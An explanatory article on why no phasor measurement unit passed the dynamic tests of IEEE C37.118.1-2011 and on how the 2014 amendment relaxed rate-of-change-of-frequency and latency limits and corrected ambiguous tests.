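# Revising a compliance standard when no existing device passes its dynamic tests

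## How a grid-measurement standard came to fail every device tested

A compliance standard states what a product must do, how to test it, and what result counts as a pass. Buyers depend on it when they cannot examine a product themselves, and manufacturers depend on it to know what to build. Occasionally, a standards body publishes new requirements and no product passes when a laboratory runs the tests.

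Engineers install phasor measurement units (PMUs) in substations to monitor the state of an electricity grid. In December 2011 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, issued the first PMU standard to set limits for changing signals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement laboratory, then tested devices from twelve manufacturers, and none met all the limits. IEEE amended the standard in 2014. Whether that was the right response depends on why the devices failed, which can't be determined from a list of failures alone.

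### What a standard contains and who writes it

One provision of the 2011 text requires a PMU to report the grid's frequency correctly while the frequency is changing. It specifies a test in which a laboratory feeds the device a signal whose frequency rises or falls by 1 hertz per second and compares each report with the true value at that instant. For one of the two classes of device, the largest error allowed is 0.005 hertz.

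*Report of Task Force on Testing and Certification* (Kezunovic, Galvan and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical test bench. It supplies a precise time to the PMU and to itself, generates voltages and currents, computes what a perfect device would report, and compares that with the PMU's output. Because the bench has errors of its own, IEEE (2011) calls for test equipment at least four times as accurate as the limit, so a laboratory checking a 1 percent limit must measure to within 0.25 percent. NIST marks a result "indeterminate" when it is too close to the limit to determine whether the device passed.

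Any one of these parts can be wrong while the others are right. A standard can state a sensible requirement but describe the test badly, or it can rely on a guessed limit even though the test is well described.

Volunteers write IEEE standards. They work by consensus in groups open to manufacturers, the utilities that buy the devices and the laboratories that test them. In 2011 the PMU group, chaired by the engineer Kenneth Martin, had 23 members, including Allen Goldstein, who later ran NIST's tests. A balloting committee of about ninety people then voted on the draft, and IEEE's Standards Board gave the final approval. IEEE does not itself test or verify anything in its standards, and nobody is obliged to use them.

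In good practice, one body writes the standard, a separate accredited laboratory tests devices, and a third, accredited body issues certificates. Kezunovic and colleagues, writing for a North American collaboration of government, utilities, vendors and researchers, found in October 2013 that no such certification process yet existed for PMUs. A manufacturer whose device failed at NIST therefore had no certificate to lose, but it could no longer truthfully claim that the device complied.

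### What a PMU measures

The voltage on an alternating-current grid is a wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country. In the simplest case it has the form

x(t) = Xm cos(2πf₀t + φ)

where Xm is the height of the wave, f₀ the nominal frequency and φ the phase angle, which tells how far the wave is shifted against a reference. A phasor packs the size and the angle into one complex number. The angle means something only if everyone uses the same reference, so each PMU takes its time from a source such as GPS and stamps every report with it. Engineers can then compare angles at substations hundreds of kilometres apart. The timing has to be good: on a 60 hertz grid, an error of one microsecond shifts the angle by 0.022 degrees.

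Interest in the technology grew after the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. Kezunovic and colleagues think it might have helped operators avert the blackout. The United States had roughly 150 networked PMUs by late 2009. A federal stimulus programme then began to put them into more than 850 substations, so utilities were buying the devices in quantity in the same years that the standard changed.

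A PMU reports the phasor, the frequency and the rate of change of frequency (ROCOF), and the 2011 standard has an error measure for each. Total vector error (TVE) covers the phasor:

TVE = √{ [(X̂r − Xr)² + (X̂i − Xi)²] / (Xr² + Xi²) }

Here Xr and Xi are the real and imaginary parts of the true phasor, and the hats mark the values the PMU reported. If one draws the two phasors as arrows from a common point, TVE is the distance between their tips divided by the length of the true arrow. A 1 percent error in size alone gives a TVE of 1 percent. So does an angle error of 0.57 degrees alone, which a clock error of 26 microseconds produces at 60 hertz. Frequency error is the absolute difference between the true and reported frequencies, in hertz, and ROCOF error is the same for ROCOF, in hertz per second.

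ROCOF is especially sensitive to noise because it is the second derivative of the phase angle, whereas frequency is the first, and each differentiation amplifies fast variations more than slow ones. If the angle wobbles by a tenth of a radian once every ten seconds, the true ROCOF never exceeds about 0.006 hertz per second. If the same wobble occurs five times a second, ROCOF reaches nearly 16 hertz per second. A little rapid noise that hardly moves the phasor can therefore swamp the ROCOF reading, and the introduction to the standard includes a warning about this.

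IEEE defined two performance classes because it is hard to combine a fast response with the removal of unwanted signals. P class (for protection) is for uses that need a fast response, and it requires no explicit filtering. M class (for measurement) is for uses that can tolerate some delay but would be harmed by unwanted signals. On a 60 hertz grid, a PMU must support six reporting rates: 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 reports a second. To comply with a class, it must meet all of that class's requirements at all six rates.

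### The tests

Steady-state tests hold the signal constant while the device measures it. The laboratory sets the frequency slightly off nominal, or the voltage above or below its rated value, waits, and reads the errors. In another test, it adds a harmonic, which is a signal at a multiple of the grid frequency, like those produced by large industrial loads, and checks that the readings stay accurate.

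The out-of-band test, which applies only to M class, is also formally a steady-state test. It checks for aliasing, in which a signal too fast for the reporting rate appears in the reports as a slower one. A PMU that sends 30 reports a second can accurately report only variations slower than 15 hertz. If a stray 80 hertz signal, 20 hertz above the nominal frequency, gets past its filters, the reports will contain a 10 hertz oscillation that does not exist on the grid. The laboratory adds an interfering signal at a tenth of the main signal's strength and varies its frequency from 10 hertz to twice the nominal frequency, skipping the band that the device is supposed to report. A device passes if its filters remove enough of the added signal.

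In a dynamic test, the input changes while the device is measuring. The 2011 standard has three kinds, and *Synchrophasor 118 Standards Update* (Martin, 2014) matches each to an event on a real grid.

- The frequency ramp raises or lowers the frequency by 1 hertz per second. It imitates a grid that has split in two, leaving each part with too much or too little generation for its load.
- The modulation test makes the size and angle of the wave swing gently to and fro, at first once in ten seconds and then faster, up to five times a second for M class. It imitates an oscillation between generators and finds out how quick a variation the device can follow.
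- The step test makes the size jump by 10 percent or the angle by 10 degrees, as happens when an operator switches equipment in or out. The laboratory measures how long the readings stay wrong, whether the time stamps are right, and how far the readings overshoot. Reports come too seldom to catch the moment of the jump, so the laboratory repeats the step about ten times, each time shifted by a fraction of a reporting interval, and merges the results into one curve.

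The 2011 limits for an M class device on a 60 hertz grid, at 60 reports a second, were these:

| Test | Input | TVE | Frequency error | ROCOF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency range | Constant, between 55 and 65 Hz | 1% | 0.005 Hz | 0.01 Hz/s |
| Harmonics | One harmonic at 10% strength | 1% | 0.025 Hz | 6 Hz/s |
| Out-of-band | Stray signal at 10% strength | 1.3% | 0.01 Hz | 0.1 Hz/s |
| Ramp | 1 Hz/s between 55 and 65 Hz | 1% | 0.005 Hz | 0.1 Hz/s |
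| Modulation | Up to 5 swings a second | 3% | 0.3 Hz | 30 Hz/s |
| Step | Jump of 10% or 10 degrees | Within 1% again after 0.079 s | Within 0.005 Hz again after 0.120 s | Within 0.01 Hz/s again after 0.129 s |

The values in the last column range from 0.01 to 30 Hz/s. Much of that spread comes from the arithmetic of second derivatives, but it also shows how much judgement went into the ROCOF limits, which nobody had set before.

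### From steady signals to changing ones

The first standard for phasor measurement units (PMUs), published in 1995, dealt with timing. Its 2005 successor introduced total vector error (TVE) and set limits on it, but only for steady-state signals, and set no limits on errors in frequency or rate of change of frequency (ROCOF). A PMU could therefore comply with the standard and still report meaningless values during a disturbance.

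Engineers knew about the gap. NASPI (2007), the collaboration for which Kezunovic and colleagues later wrote, included a section on dynamic performance tests in its guide to testing PMUs. Two years later, the Brazilian grid operator hired NIST to test devices for frequency, ROCOF and some dynamic conditions. *2014 NIST Assessment of Phasor Measurement Unit Performance* (Goldstein, 2016) reports that this contract led NIST to propose dynamic tests to the IEEE working group. The group adopted many of them, along with others from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency with its own PMU laboratory. IEEE (2011) approved the new standard, C37.118.1-2011, on 7 December 2011 and published it three weeks later. IEEE argued that people would use PMU data above all in severe disturbances, while the old limits covered only calm conditions.

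Goldstein writes that many of the limits drew on extensive NIST testing of real and simulated PMUs. The working group also published a reference model with the standard, a complete signal-processing design meant to show that a device could meet the limits. The group expected many real products to perform better than the model.

In 2012 NIST invited every PMU manufacturer it knew of to send in a device. Twelve did, some sending products already on sale and others prototypes. NIST gave each company its own results and left the companies' names out of its publications. Goldstein's *NIST 2013 Assessment of PMU Performance* reported the early finding that none of the devices passed all the limits of the 2011 standard.

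The failure of every device is less bad than it sounds. The standard has two classes, six reporting rates, and several tests with up to three error measures each. Missing a single limit is enough to fail a class, so a PMU could be excellent nearly everywhere and still fail. NIST had run an estimated 80,000 individual tests by October 2013, but it was still developing and calibrating some of them then. Kezunovic and colleagues also cautioned that nobody had verified the laboratories, so two of them might get different results from the same device.

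*Lessons learned from the NIST assessment of PMUs* (Goldstein, 2014) reports that all twelve devices failed the out-of-band test, though the final report says only that "many" of the devices first submitted did. Devices also failed when the signal was steady. In the frequency-range test, which holds the frequency constant and is about the easiest of the tests, five of the seven devices in the first table of results NIST showed missed the ROCOF limit in most of the configurations listed, though their phasors were mostly within 1 percent. The usual account, that devices failed because of the dynamic tests, is therefore only partly right, since many also failed steady-signal tests because of new limits on quantities that nobody had previously checked.

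### Devices built for the old test

Some of the dynamic failures can be traced to how a PMU calculates a phasor. It uses a short stretch of the wave, and the calculation is most accurate when that stretch contains a whole number of cycles. A fixed length can be chosen to fit at exactly 60 hertz, but at 62 hertz the same stretch also includes part of an extra cycle, which causes an error.

Frequency tracking can reduce this error. The device estimates the signal's frequency and adjusts its sampling or calculation to match. On a steady 62 hertz signal, the estimate settles, the measured stretch again contains a whole number of cycles, and the error almost vanishes. This was a good design under the 2005 standard, whose limits covered only steady signals. Adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to the incoming signal, served the same purpose.

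Frequency tracking causes errors on a ramp because the device needs time to form its estimate, and by then the frequency has changed. At 1 hertz per second, a tracker that lags by a fifth of a second is always tuned 0.2 hertz away from the signal it is measuring. Goldstein's final report lists the adaptive algorithms' failure to keep up with the changing signal as one of several causes. His 2014 slides compare the results from a single device, identified only as PMU C, with tracking switched on and then off. Tracking gave very good phasor accuracy on steady signals but worse behaviour on the ramp. Only a setting had changed, so he advised utilities to know their settings. A manufacturer that claims compliance must state the settings it used in the tests, but a utility is free to choose others.

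A second fault could have gone unnoticed for years under steady-state testing. Some devices calculated the frequency correctly, but for a slightly earlier moment than the one on the time stamp. This makes no difference on a constant signal, because the frequency does not change. On a ramp of 1 hertz per second, each millisecond of mismatch adds 0.001 hertz of error. One device's time stamp was off by about 34 milliseconds, which produced an error of about 0.034 hertz, nearly seven times the M class limit. Devices from four of the twelve manufacturers had this fault.

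The companies had built their devices to pass the existing test, which left out the conditions that mattered most. The devices could therefore fail the dynamic tests without any bad faith or poor engineering.

### Four possible diagnoses

When every product fails, the limit may be out of reach, either for any design or only for the affordable hardware of the day. This standard had both problems. In its summary of the 2014 amendment, IEEE conceded that the published models could not achieve a few of the requirements and that available hardware could meet others only with extreme difficulty. In NIST's early table, even the reference model, which was supposed to prove that the limits were achievable, missed one of them.

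The test may be faulty. If two laboratories can read its description differently, it will produce failures that have nothing to do with the device. NIST found such ambiguities in the ramp test. A faulty test can also pass a useless device.

Requirements that are reasonable on their own may conflict. To reject stray signals, a PMU has to filter over a longer stretch of the wave, which makes it slower to settle after a step. NIST's results for the reference model and some of the devices indicated that the 2011 standard required more rejection from M class units than its time limits for the step test allowed.

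Alternatively, the devices may be poor. A device that reports the frequency from 34 milliseconds before the time stamp is defective under any interpretation of the standard, and some manufacturers fixed this with new firmware.

All four of these were true for PMUs, sometimes for the same device, and each calls for a different remedy. New firmware will not help a company whose device fails an impossible limit. Relaxing the limit for a device whose frequency reading is late removes its maker's only reason to fix the delay. The overall result, that none of the twelve devices tested passed, does not show which remedy is needed.

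## The case for relaxing the limits

The working group that set the 2011 limits also relaxed them. In January 2013, thirteen months after IEEE approved the standard, Kenneth Martin's group applied for permission to amend it. A task force began modelling and testing to find out why devices were failing. IEEE's Standards Board approved the amendment on 27 March 2014.

Meanwhile, utilities were buying PMUs and needed to know what was about to change. NASPI's *Performance and Standards Task Team Announcement Regarding IEEE Standard C37.118.1-2011* (2013), a three-page letter from a team of engineers dated 19 June, listed the requirements that had proved hard to meet, the changes the group planned and the group's guidelines. Interoperability, meaning that devices from different makers give comparable readings, would remain the purpose of the standard. The ROCOF limits would be loosened, because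 noise easily corrupts ROCOF and the group did not want it to dictate how companies designed PMUs. The reference model would get longer filters to measure frequency well, since many people use that reading. In March 2014, Martin said the amendment relaxed or suspended the limits on ROCOF "so it does not drive designs".

The argument for relaxing the limits has merit even if the manufacturers' interests are set aside. The group had derived the ROCOF limits from simulations that left out the noise of real converters. To meet them, a company would have had to design its whole device around measuring ROCOF, which would have made it slower. Nobody had shown that users needed ROCOF measured that accurately.

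### What the amendment relaxed

| Requirement | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ROCOF error limit | 0.01 Hz/s | 0.1 Hz/s |
| ROCOF error, out-of-band test | 0.1 Hz/s | No limit |
| ROCOF error, M class harmonic test | 6 Hz/s, or 2 Hz/s at 20 reports a second or fewer | No limit |
| M class reporting latency | 5 reporting intervals | 7 reporting intervals |
| M class settling time after a step | 0.079 s for the phasor at 60 reports a second | Longer |

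Reporting latency is the time between a report's time stamp and the moment the report leaves the device. The M class allowance rose from 83 to 117 milliseconds at 60 reports a second, and from 500 to 700 milliseconds at 10 reports a second.

Goldstein's final report describes the ROCOF limits as relaxed for all tests, but some modulation limits were an exception. They had been so loose that a device reporting only zero would pass, and the group revised them so that it would fail.

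The NASPI team had also announced that the group would suspend the ROCOF limits for step tests, but the group did not do so. NIST's final results, which apply the 2014 limits, still include a pass or fail for how quickly the ROCOF reading settles after a step. *Synchrophasor Standards* (Martin, 2016) lists suspended ROCOF limits only for the harmonic and out-of-band tests, and a longer settling time for every measurement in the step tests. Some devices on sale failed the remaining step-test requirement, so the group evidently did not remove every limit that manufacturers had trouble meeting. The device NIST called PMU A failed it at all six P class reporting rates and at one of the six M class rates.

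### How little noise the old limit allowed

A PMU's analogue-to-digital converter adds small random errors when it digitises the incoming voltage, and the calculations that follow add more. Goldstein reports that many PMUs already installed on grids were susceptible to this internal noise. The group had set its ROCOF limits by simulating the reference model without the noise.

The omission matters because of the way devices obtain ROCOF. As Derviškadić, Zuo and colleagues (2018), in *Under Frequency Load Shedding based on PMU Estimates of Frequency and ROCOF*, explain, most PMUs subtract one frequency reading from the next and divide by the time between them:

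ROCOF = (f₂ − f₁) × Fs

Here f₁ and f₂ are successive frequency readings and Fs is the number of reports a second. At 60 reports a second, keeping the ROCOF error on a steady signal within 0.01 hertz per second means that successive readings can differ by no more than 0.01 ÷ 60 hertz, or about 0.17 millihertz.

The standard limited the error in ROCOF (rate of change of frequency) to 0.01 hertz per second, but it let each frequency reading be wrong by 5 millihertz. If one reading is 5 millihertz too high and the next is 5 millihertz too low, both pass the frequency test. Their errors differ by 10 millihertz, so at 60 readings per second the ROCOF error is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 hertz per second, sixty times the limit.

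That is the worst case, because an error that stays the same from one reading to the next cancels in the subtraction. A device that always reads 5 millihertz too high could still report ROCOF perfectly. Noise doesn't cancel, because it changes with every reading. A grid recording in Martin's 2016 slides shows this effect. The voltage varies normally, and the frequency varies similarly with a little apparent noise. ROCOF follows the same swing, but Martin describes its signal as dominated by noise.

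The limit looks even stricter when expressed as a phase angle. If a device also calculates frequency from successive angles, each ROCOF reading depends on three angles. At 60 reports a second, on a steady signal, the ROCOF error reaches 0.01 hertz per second when the middle angle is only 0.0005 degrees from the midpoint of its neighbours, which is equivalent to a timing error of 23 billionths of a second. The phasor limit allows an angle error of 0.57 degrees, more than a thousand times as much.

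A manufacturer could suppress the noise by comparing frequencies over a longer time. Derviškadić and colleagues note that dedicated ROCOF relays typically use half a second, and over that span a discrepancy of 10 millihertz produces an error of only 0.02 hertz per second. But the 2011 step test required an M class device reporting 60 times a second to bring its ROCOF reading back within the limit in at most 0.129 seconds, so a device that averaged for half a second would have failed that test instead.

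The NASPI team also noticed that a PMU that sends ROCOF as an integer reports it in steps of 0.01 hertz per second, the same size as the old limit. If the true value is zero, the device passes if its reading is zero or one step off, but fails if it is two steps off. According to the NASPI letter, this "leaves no margin for errors".

Raising the limit to 0.1 hertz per second allowed ten of these steps. At 60 reports a second, successive frequency readings could now differ by 1.7 millihertz. A 5 millihertz frequency limit permits a difference of 10 millihertz, so the relaxed limit was still six times stricter and remained a real test of a device's noise.

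Converter noise is a good reason to raise the smallest limit, but it doesn't explain why the group removed others. The M class harmonic test already allowed a ROCOF error of 6 hertz per second at the higher reporting rates, ten times the worst case above. The group removed that limit and the out-of-band one for a reason related to filters.

### A filter cannot be both selective and quick

A PMU calculates each reading from a stretch of the wave called the window. Its filter is the set of weights it gives to the samples in the window. To separate two signals of nearly the same frequency, the PMU has to sample them long enough for the phase difference between them to change measurably, so a selective filter needs a long window.

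In *Filter design masks for C37.118.1a-compliant … Phasor Measurement Units* (2015), Roscoe, Dickerson and Martin, who chairs the working group, worked out how selective an M class filter has to be. They found that the hardest reporting rate to design for is 25 a second, one of the rates used on 50 hertz grids. At that rate the device must follow swings of up to 5 hertz while blocking signals 12.5 hertz or more from the nominal frequency.

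The formula for the out-of-band test shows how much the demand differs between the three measurements. In one example, a device sends 30 reports a second and receives a stray signal 15 hertz away from the grid frequency, at a tenth of the main signal's strength. The 2011 reference model's filter was designed to weaken such signals by a factor of ten, or 20 decibels.

- What remains is 1 percent of the main signal, so the TVE is 1 percent. This is within the limit of 1.3 percent.
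- The remnant makes the phase angle wobble by up to 0.01 radian, 15 times a second. The frequency error is 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 hertz, fifteen times the limit. To pass, the filter would have to weaken the stray signal by a factor of 150, or about 44 decibels.
- Differentiating again, to get ROCOF, multiplies the error by 2π × 15, or about 94. A device that only just met the frequency limit would have a ROCOF error of 0.94 hertz per second, against a limit of 0.1. To pass, its filter would have to weaken the stray signal by a factor of about 1,400, or 63 decibels.

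With the ROCOF limit in place, a company would have had to choose its filter almost entirely to meet that limit. The group removed it but kept the frequency limit of 0.01 hertz. As a result, the reference model's filter became stronger. Roscoe and colleagues estimate that the amended standard requires more than 40 decibels of rejection. A company that had designed its filter only for the TVE limit now needed a stronger one.

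The stronger filter lengthened the delay before each report. Roscoe and colleagues estimate that one published design for 50 reports a second, with a window of about six cycles of the wave, would need a window of about ten to comply with the amendment. The time stamp normally marks the middle of the window, so the device has to wait for the second half to arrive. At one report per cycle, half of a ten-cycle window lasts five reporting intervals. That wait used up the old latency allowance, leaving no time for calculation, while the new allowance is two intervals longer.

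The step test has the same problem. While the window contains the jump, the device mixes the old value with the new one. A ten-cycle window at 60 hertz lasts 167 milliseconds. The reading settles sooner because the filter gives little weight to the ends of the window, but Goldstein judged the 2011 phasor limit of 79 milliseconds too short.

Some designs avoid the conflict without resolving it. Roscoe and colleagues list several academic algorithms with windows of two to five cycles, which are too short to block stray signals well enough for the out-of-band test. Other algorithms detect a stray signal and remove just that frequency. They may pass a test that uses one stray signal at a time but may do badly near an arc furnace, which disturbs the grid at many frequencies at once.

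If a filter cannot be both selective and quick, the group had to decide which property to sacrifice. M class users can by definition tolerate some delay, so allowing a longer one should have hurt them least. NIST had also tested several revisions of a device from one manufacturer before concluding that some designs could not meet the old latency limit, which was some evidence that effort alone would not solve the problem.

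### The reference model failed too

The P class version of IEEE's reference model met all its requirements. According to the NASPI letter, the M class version failed in three places:

- the frequency-range test at 30 reports a second on a 60 hertz grid
- most of the frequency and ROCOF limits in the out-of-band test
- the TVE limit in the ramp test, at some reporting rates.

NIST found ambiguities in the published description of the model and an error in the table of M class filter settings. The amendment corrected one filter's reference frequency and its order, a measure of its length. But correcting the table could not have made the old limits achievable. The 2011 text gives the model's intended rejection as 20 decibels, and the arithmetic above shows that a filter with that much rejection cannot meet the old out-of-band frequency limit at 30 reports a second.

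The reference model's failure is a different kind of evidence from the failure of twelve commercial devices. A company may have skimped on the design or built for the 2005 standard, but the reference model had no production costs, no converter noise and no older product to stay compatible with. When it failed, the group lost its main reason to believe that its M class limits were achievable.

The reference model's failure to meet the 2011 limits didn't prove that they were impossible to meet. IEEE states in the 2011 text that the model is not the only way to build a PMU, nor necessarily a recommended one. Roscoe and colleagues mention an earlier published algorithm that met the 2011 M class requirements at 50 reports a second. However, the standard requires compliance at every reporting rate, and because of what the NASPI team took for a misprint, the 2011 table allowed the phasor an unusually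 long time to settle at that rate. It allowed 0.199 seconds, compared with 0.182 seconds at 30 reports a second and 0.079 at 60.

### What an unattainable limit costs

The NASPI team explained that keeping an unattainable limit as an ambition works badly in an IEEE standard, because manufacturers are expected to meet a standard in full, unlike the guides IEEE also publishes. One such limit makes every device non-compliant, so a buyer learns nothing from the verdict. An otherwise excellent PMU would fail M class if its ROCOF reading were two steps out or its frequency reading were 34 milliseconds late.

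This would have undermined interoperability, which IEEE calls the primary purpose of the standard. Two PMUs with different algorithms give similar measurements of a steady signal, but their measurements differ more when the signal is changing. The 2011 limits were meant to keep that difference small, which they could do only if manufacturers built devices to meet them. In *Synchrophasor Standards Development & Support*, a presentation to the US Department of Energy in the same month as the NASPI letter, Martin (2013) warned that the requirements "may exceed current technology". The risks he listed included proprietary methods outside the standard, which give a vendor a marketing advantage but cause problems for users, and the development of rival standards.

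The timing made these risks more serious. By Martin's count, $308 million in federal grants, with a further 50 percent in co-funding, was paying for projects that had installed about 1,000 PMUs across North America. Brazil, India, China, Russia and other countries used or referred to the same family of standards. The IEEE text was also about to become the starting point for a joint standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so any faulty limit would have carried over into that work.

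### Whether anyone needed the old limits

These arguments concern what devices could do. A critic can reply that a limit may be necessary even if it is hard to meet. A utility that needs an accurate ROCOF reading still needs one when manufacturers find it difficult to provide.

The group answered that the old limits had not come from users' needs either. Martin told the Department of Energy that applications ought to dictate requirements, but that "here requirements anticipate applications", because too few applications had specific ones. The 2011 text contained the first formal definitions of frequency and ROCOF for these devices, and the technology was still developing. The limit of 0.01 hertz per second had come from simulation, so a new simulation or a measurement was reason enough to change it. The case for keeping it would have been much stronger if it had been based on, say, the accuracy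 that a particular protection scheme requires.

Goldstein reports that the group decided, "from what was known to date" about applications using M class data, that latency did not need to be a critical factor in M class designs. The group also judged that ROCOF performance did not need limits as stringent as the old ones. He doesn't describe a survey or name any application behind either judgement, and he adds that research into what applications need was still going on in February 2016, nearly two years after IEEE published the amendment.

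The NASPI team gave users a chance to object. It acknowledged that most of the changes were meant to help products conform and suggested that users meet with their manufacturers to find out whether any change would harm their applications. This left utilities responsible for identifying problems, though many were only beginning to use the data.

The group could say that nobody had demonstrated a need for the old limits, but it could not show that the new ones were good enough. Roscoe and colleagues, who include the group's chair, acknowledge that the amended limits reflect what the reference model and the major manufacturers' devices can achieve, and not necessarily what applications require, because the industry had not yet quantified those requirements well.

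This is enough to justify raising the smallest ROCOF limit, since nobody had asked for the precision needed to meet the old one, and rounding alone could use up the error it allowed. It is a weaker reason for having no limit in the harmonic and out-of-band tests. Roscoe and colleagues report that many actual PMUs measure ROCOF very well even with harmonics and stray signals present, and that an M class device with a window of 200 to 400 milliseconds can potentially keep its error far below 0.1 hertz per second. The group could have kept a looser limit in both tests until it knew more about users' needs, even if some companies had to improve their filters. Roscoe and colleagues propose roughly this approach for a later version, in which the group would first find out what ROCOF accuracy each application requires and then set limits that are both useful and achievable.

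## The case for correcting the test first

A reading depends on the test as well as on the device, but those who would relax the limits accept NIST's readings and question whether the limits were reasonable. A product that fails a test others have passed is probably at fault. But when every product fails, the fault may lie in the test, because nobody has shown that even a perfect device would pass. On this view, a standards body should repair the test before it changes the limits or blames the manufacturers, because it cannot judge either until then.

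There was reason to suspect the 2011 PMU standard itself. Martin told utilities in March 2014 that developers and testers had reported significant misprints in it and wording that could be read two ways. The amendment corrected several of the tests.

### Two swings in one test

The 2011 modulation test had two parts. In one, the laboratory varied the wave's size (its amplitude) back and forth by 10 percent and its angle by 0.1 radian at the same time. In the other, it varied only the angle.

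NIST ran the combined part on twelve devices. Goldstein reports that some had trouble with the angle, some with the amplitude and some with both, and that it was hard to tell from a combined result how much each contributed. The two effects sometimes reinforced each other and sometimes cancelled out, which also made it difficult to set a realistic limit.

Errors that cancel in the combined test could hide a fault. Suppose a P class device reports 60 times a second, so its frequency error may not exceed 0.06 hertz. The swing in angle makes its frequency reading wrong by up to 0.05 hertz, and the swing in amplitude, which should not affect the frequency, makes it wrong by up to 0.08 hertz. If the two errors peak together with opposite signs, the combined error is 0.03 hertz and the device passes, as it does in the angle-only part. If they have the same sign, the combined error is 0.13 hertz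 and the device fails, although its faults are no larger.

The amendment replaced the part of the test that varied amplitude and angle together with one that varies only the amplitude. In NIST's final results, the device called PMU B passed every amplitude test but failed some of the angle tests, so its manufacturer knew to look for the problem in how the device handled changes in angle.

The new version is also slightly easier to pass. Roscoe and colleagues show that a device stays within the 3 percent TVE limit if its filter lets through at least 70 percent of a 10 percent swing. When amplitude and angle swing together, the phasor moves about 1.4 times as far, so by the same reasoning the filter would need to let through about 79 percent. Goldstein's reasons for the change are about diagnosis and the difficulty of setting limits, but correcting a test can still lower the requirement unintentionally.

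### Where the ramp begins and ends

In the ramp test, the true ROCOF jumps from zero to 1 hertz per second when the ramp starts and back to zero when it ends. Near these moments, a PMU's window covers part of the ramp and part of the steady signal, so its readings are bound to be wrong. The 2011 text therefore allowed errors during a "transition time" and required laboratories to ignore the two reporting intervals (33 milliseconds at 60 reports a second) on either side of each change.

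Two intervals was too short a time for the filters that M class devices need. A ten-cycle window extends 83 milliseconds on either side of the time stamp, so reports still include some of the steady signal well after the two intervals have passed.

It was also unclear which readings to ignore. If the ramp starts at a reporting time, one report falls exactly at the end of the second interval. A device that averages ROCOF over a ten-cycle window with a common bell-shaped weighting would read about 0.15 hertz per second too low in that report, exceeding the limit of 0.1. In the next report it would be only 0.05 too low. The device could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the laboratory counted that boundary report.

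A further problem was where to start the ramp. At ten reports a second, the M class range extends 2 hertz on either side of the nominal frequency, and the two ignored intervals last 0.2 seconds, during which the frequency changes by 0.2 hertz. A laboratory that starts the ramp at the edge of the range never checks the outermost 0.2 hertz, but starting further out exposes the device to frequencies it does not have to handle.

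The amendment replaced the transition time with a defined exclusion interval and kept the ramp inside the specified bandwidth. Martin lists the longer exclusion among the relaxed requirements, and it does exclude more bad readings. But the ramp test is meant to check how well a device tracks a steady change. The step test already measures how quickly the device settles after a sudden change, so counting the same delay in both tests would penalise a long filter twice.

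The test of reporting latency had a similar flaw. In one clause, IEEE defines latency as the time between the time stamp and the moment the report leaves the device. In a later clause, IEEE also includes the wait between an event on the grid and the next report, and concludes that latency always exceeds one reporting interval. If a P class device sends ten reports a second, each 30 milliseconds after its time stamp, its latency is 30 milliseconds under the first definition and more than 100 under the second. IEEE clarified this test in the amendment.

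### Frequency errors without a sign

Frequency error is an absolute value, so a reading 0.03 hertz too high counts the same as one 0.03 hertz too low. The absolute value is enough to determine whether a device passes, but Goldstein points out that it makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

If a device's frequency reading lags, it is too low while the frequency is rising and too high while it is falling. A constant offset makes the reading wrong in the same direction on both ramps, and noise scatters it in both directions. All three faults can produce similar absolute errors, but dividing the average signed error by the ramp rate gives the delay. NIST used this method to find that one device was 34 milliseconds late. By March 2014, three of the four manufacturers whose devices had this fault had fixed it.

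The ramp test cannot reveal a late ROCOF reading because the true ROCOF stays at 1 hertz per second throughout. Goldstein notes that only the phase modulation test, which varies the phase angle, can reveal the delay. The 2011 limits for that test were so loose that a device could pass without measuring ROCOF at all.

### A device that always reports zero

A null device does nothing useful, so a test it can pass doesn't test much. Here, the null device measures the phasor and frequency properly but always reports a ROCOF of zero.

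In the phase modulation test, the angle swings by 0.1 radian f times a second:

φ(t) = 0.1 cos(2πft)

Dividing the rate of change of the angle by 2π gives the deviation from the nominal frequency, which peaks at 0.1f hertz. Differentiating again gives ROCOF, which peaks at

0.2πf² hertz per second

At two swings a second, the frequency deviates by up to 0.2 hertz and its rate of change (ROCOF) reaches 2.5 hertz per second. A null device, which always reports zero ROCOF, is therefore wrong by at most 2.5 hertz per second. That is within the 2011 limit of 3 hertz per second for a P class device sending 30 or 60 reports a second.

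The limits depended on the class and the reporting rate:

| Class | Reports a second | Fastest swing | Peak true ROCOF | 2011 limit | Null device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 Hz | 0.6 Hz/s | 0.2 Hz/s | Fails |
| P | 20 | 2 Hz | 2.5 Hz/s | 0.2 Hz/s | Fails |
| P | 30 or 60 | 2 Hz | 2.5 Hz/s | 3 Hz/s | Passes |
| M | 10 | 2 Hz | 2.5 Hz/s | 2 Hz/s | Fails |
| M | 20 | 4 Hz | 10 Hz/s | 2 Hz/s | Fails |
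| M | 30 or 60 | 5 Hz | 15.7 Hz/s | 30 Hz/s | Passes |

P class devices receive the same signal at 20 reports a second as at 30, but the ROCOF error limit is fifteen times looser at 30. In a note to these limits, IEEE explains that ROCOF errors are a small fraction of the measured values. But at the higher reporting rates, the limits were larger than the measured values.

A P class device could also pass while reporting ROCOF late. If its readings were correct but 0.1 seconds late, its largest error at two swings a second would be 2.95 hertz per second, just inside the limit. On a 60 hertz grid, that delay is six cycles, which is long for a device intended for fast protection.

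The limits on the other quantities were better, to varying degrees. A device that ignored the swing in angle would have a TVE of 10 percent and fail the 3 percent limit at every swing rate. But an M class device that always reported 60 hertz could pass the frequency limit for up to three swings a second, because its error would be at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 hertz, which is the limit at the higher reporting rates.

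The null device would still have failed the 2011 standard as a whole. It fails the modulation test at the lower reporting rates, and it fails the ramp test at every rate because the true ROCOF there is 1 hertz per second and the error limit is 0.1. It makes no error in the other tests, because it always reports zero and the true ROCOF is zero when the signal is steady and before and after a step. These include the frequency-range test, in which many real devices exceeded the limit of 0.01 hertz per second because of noise.

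The working group tightened the modulation limits only slightly in the amendment. According to Goldstein, a device that always reports zero would still fail only at the highest modulation frequencies, which are generally not seen at substations. He adds that engineers have measured faster and larger swings where generators connect to the grid. The group could probably have tightened the limits further, at least for P class. Derviškadić and colleagues write that most recent algorithms outperform the P class limits and keep ROCOF errors below a few hundred millihertz per second in any test condition.

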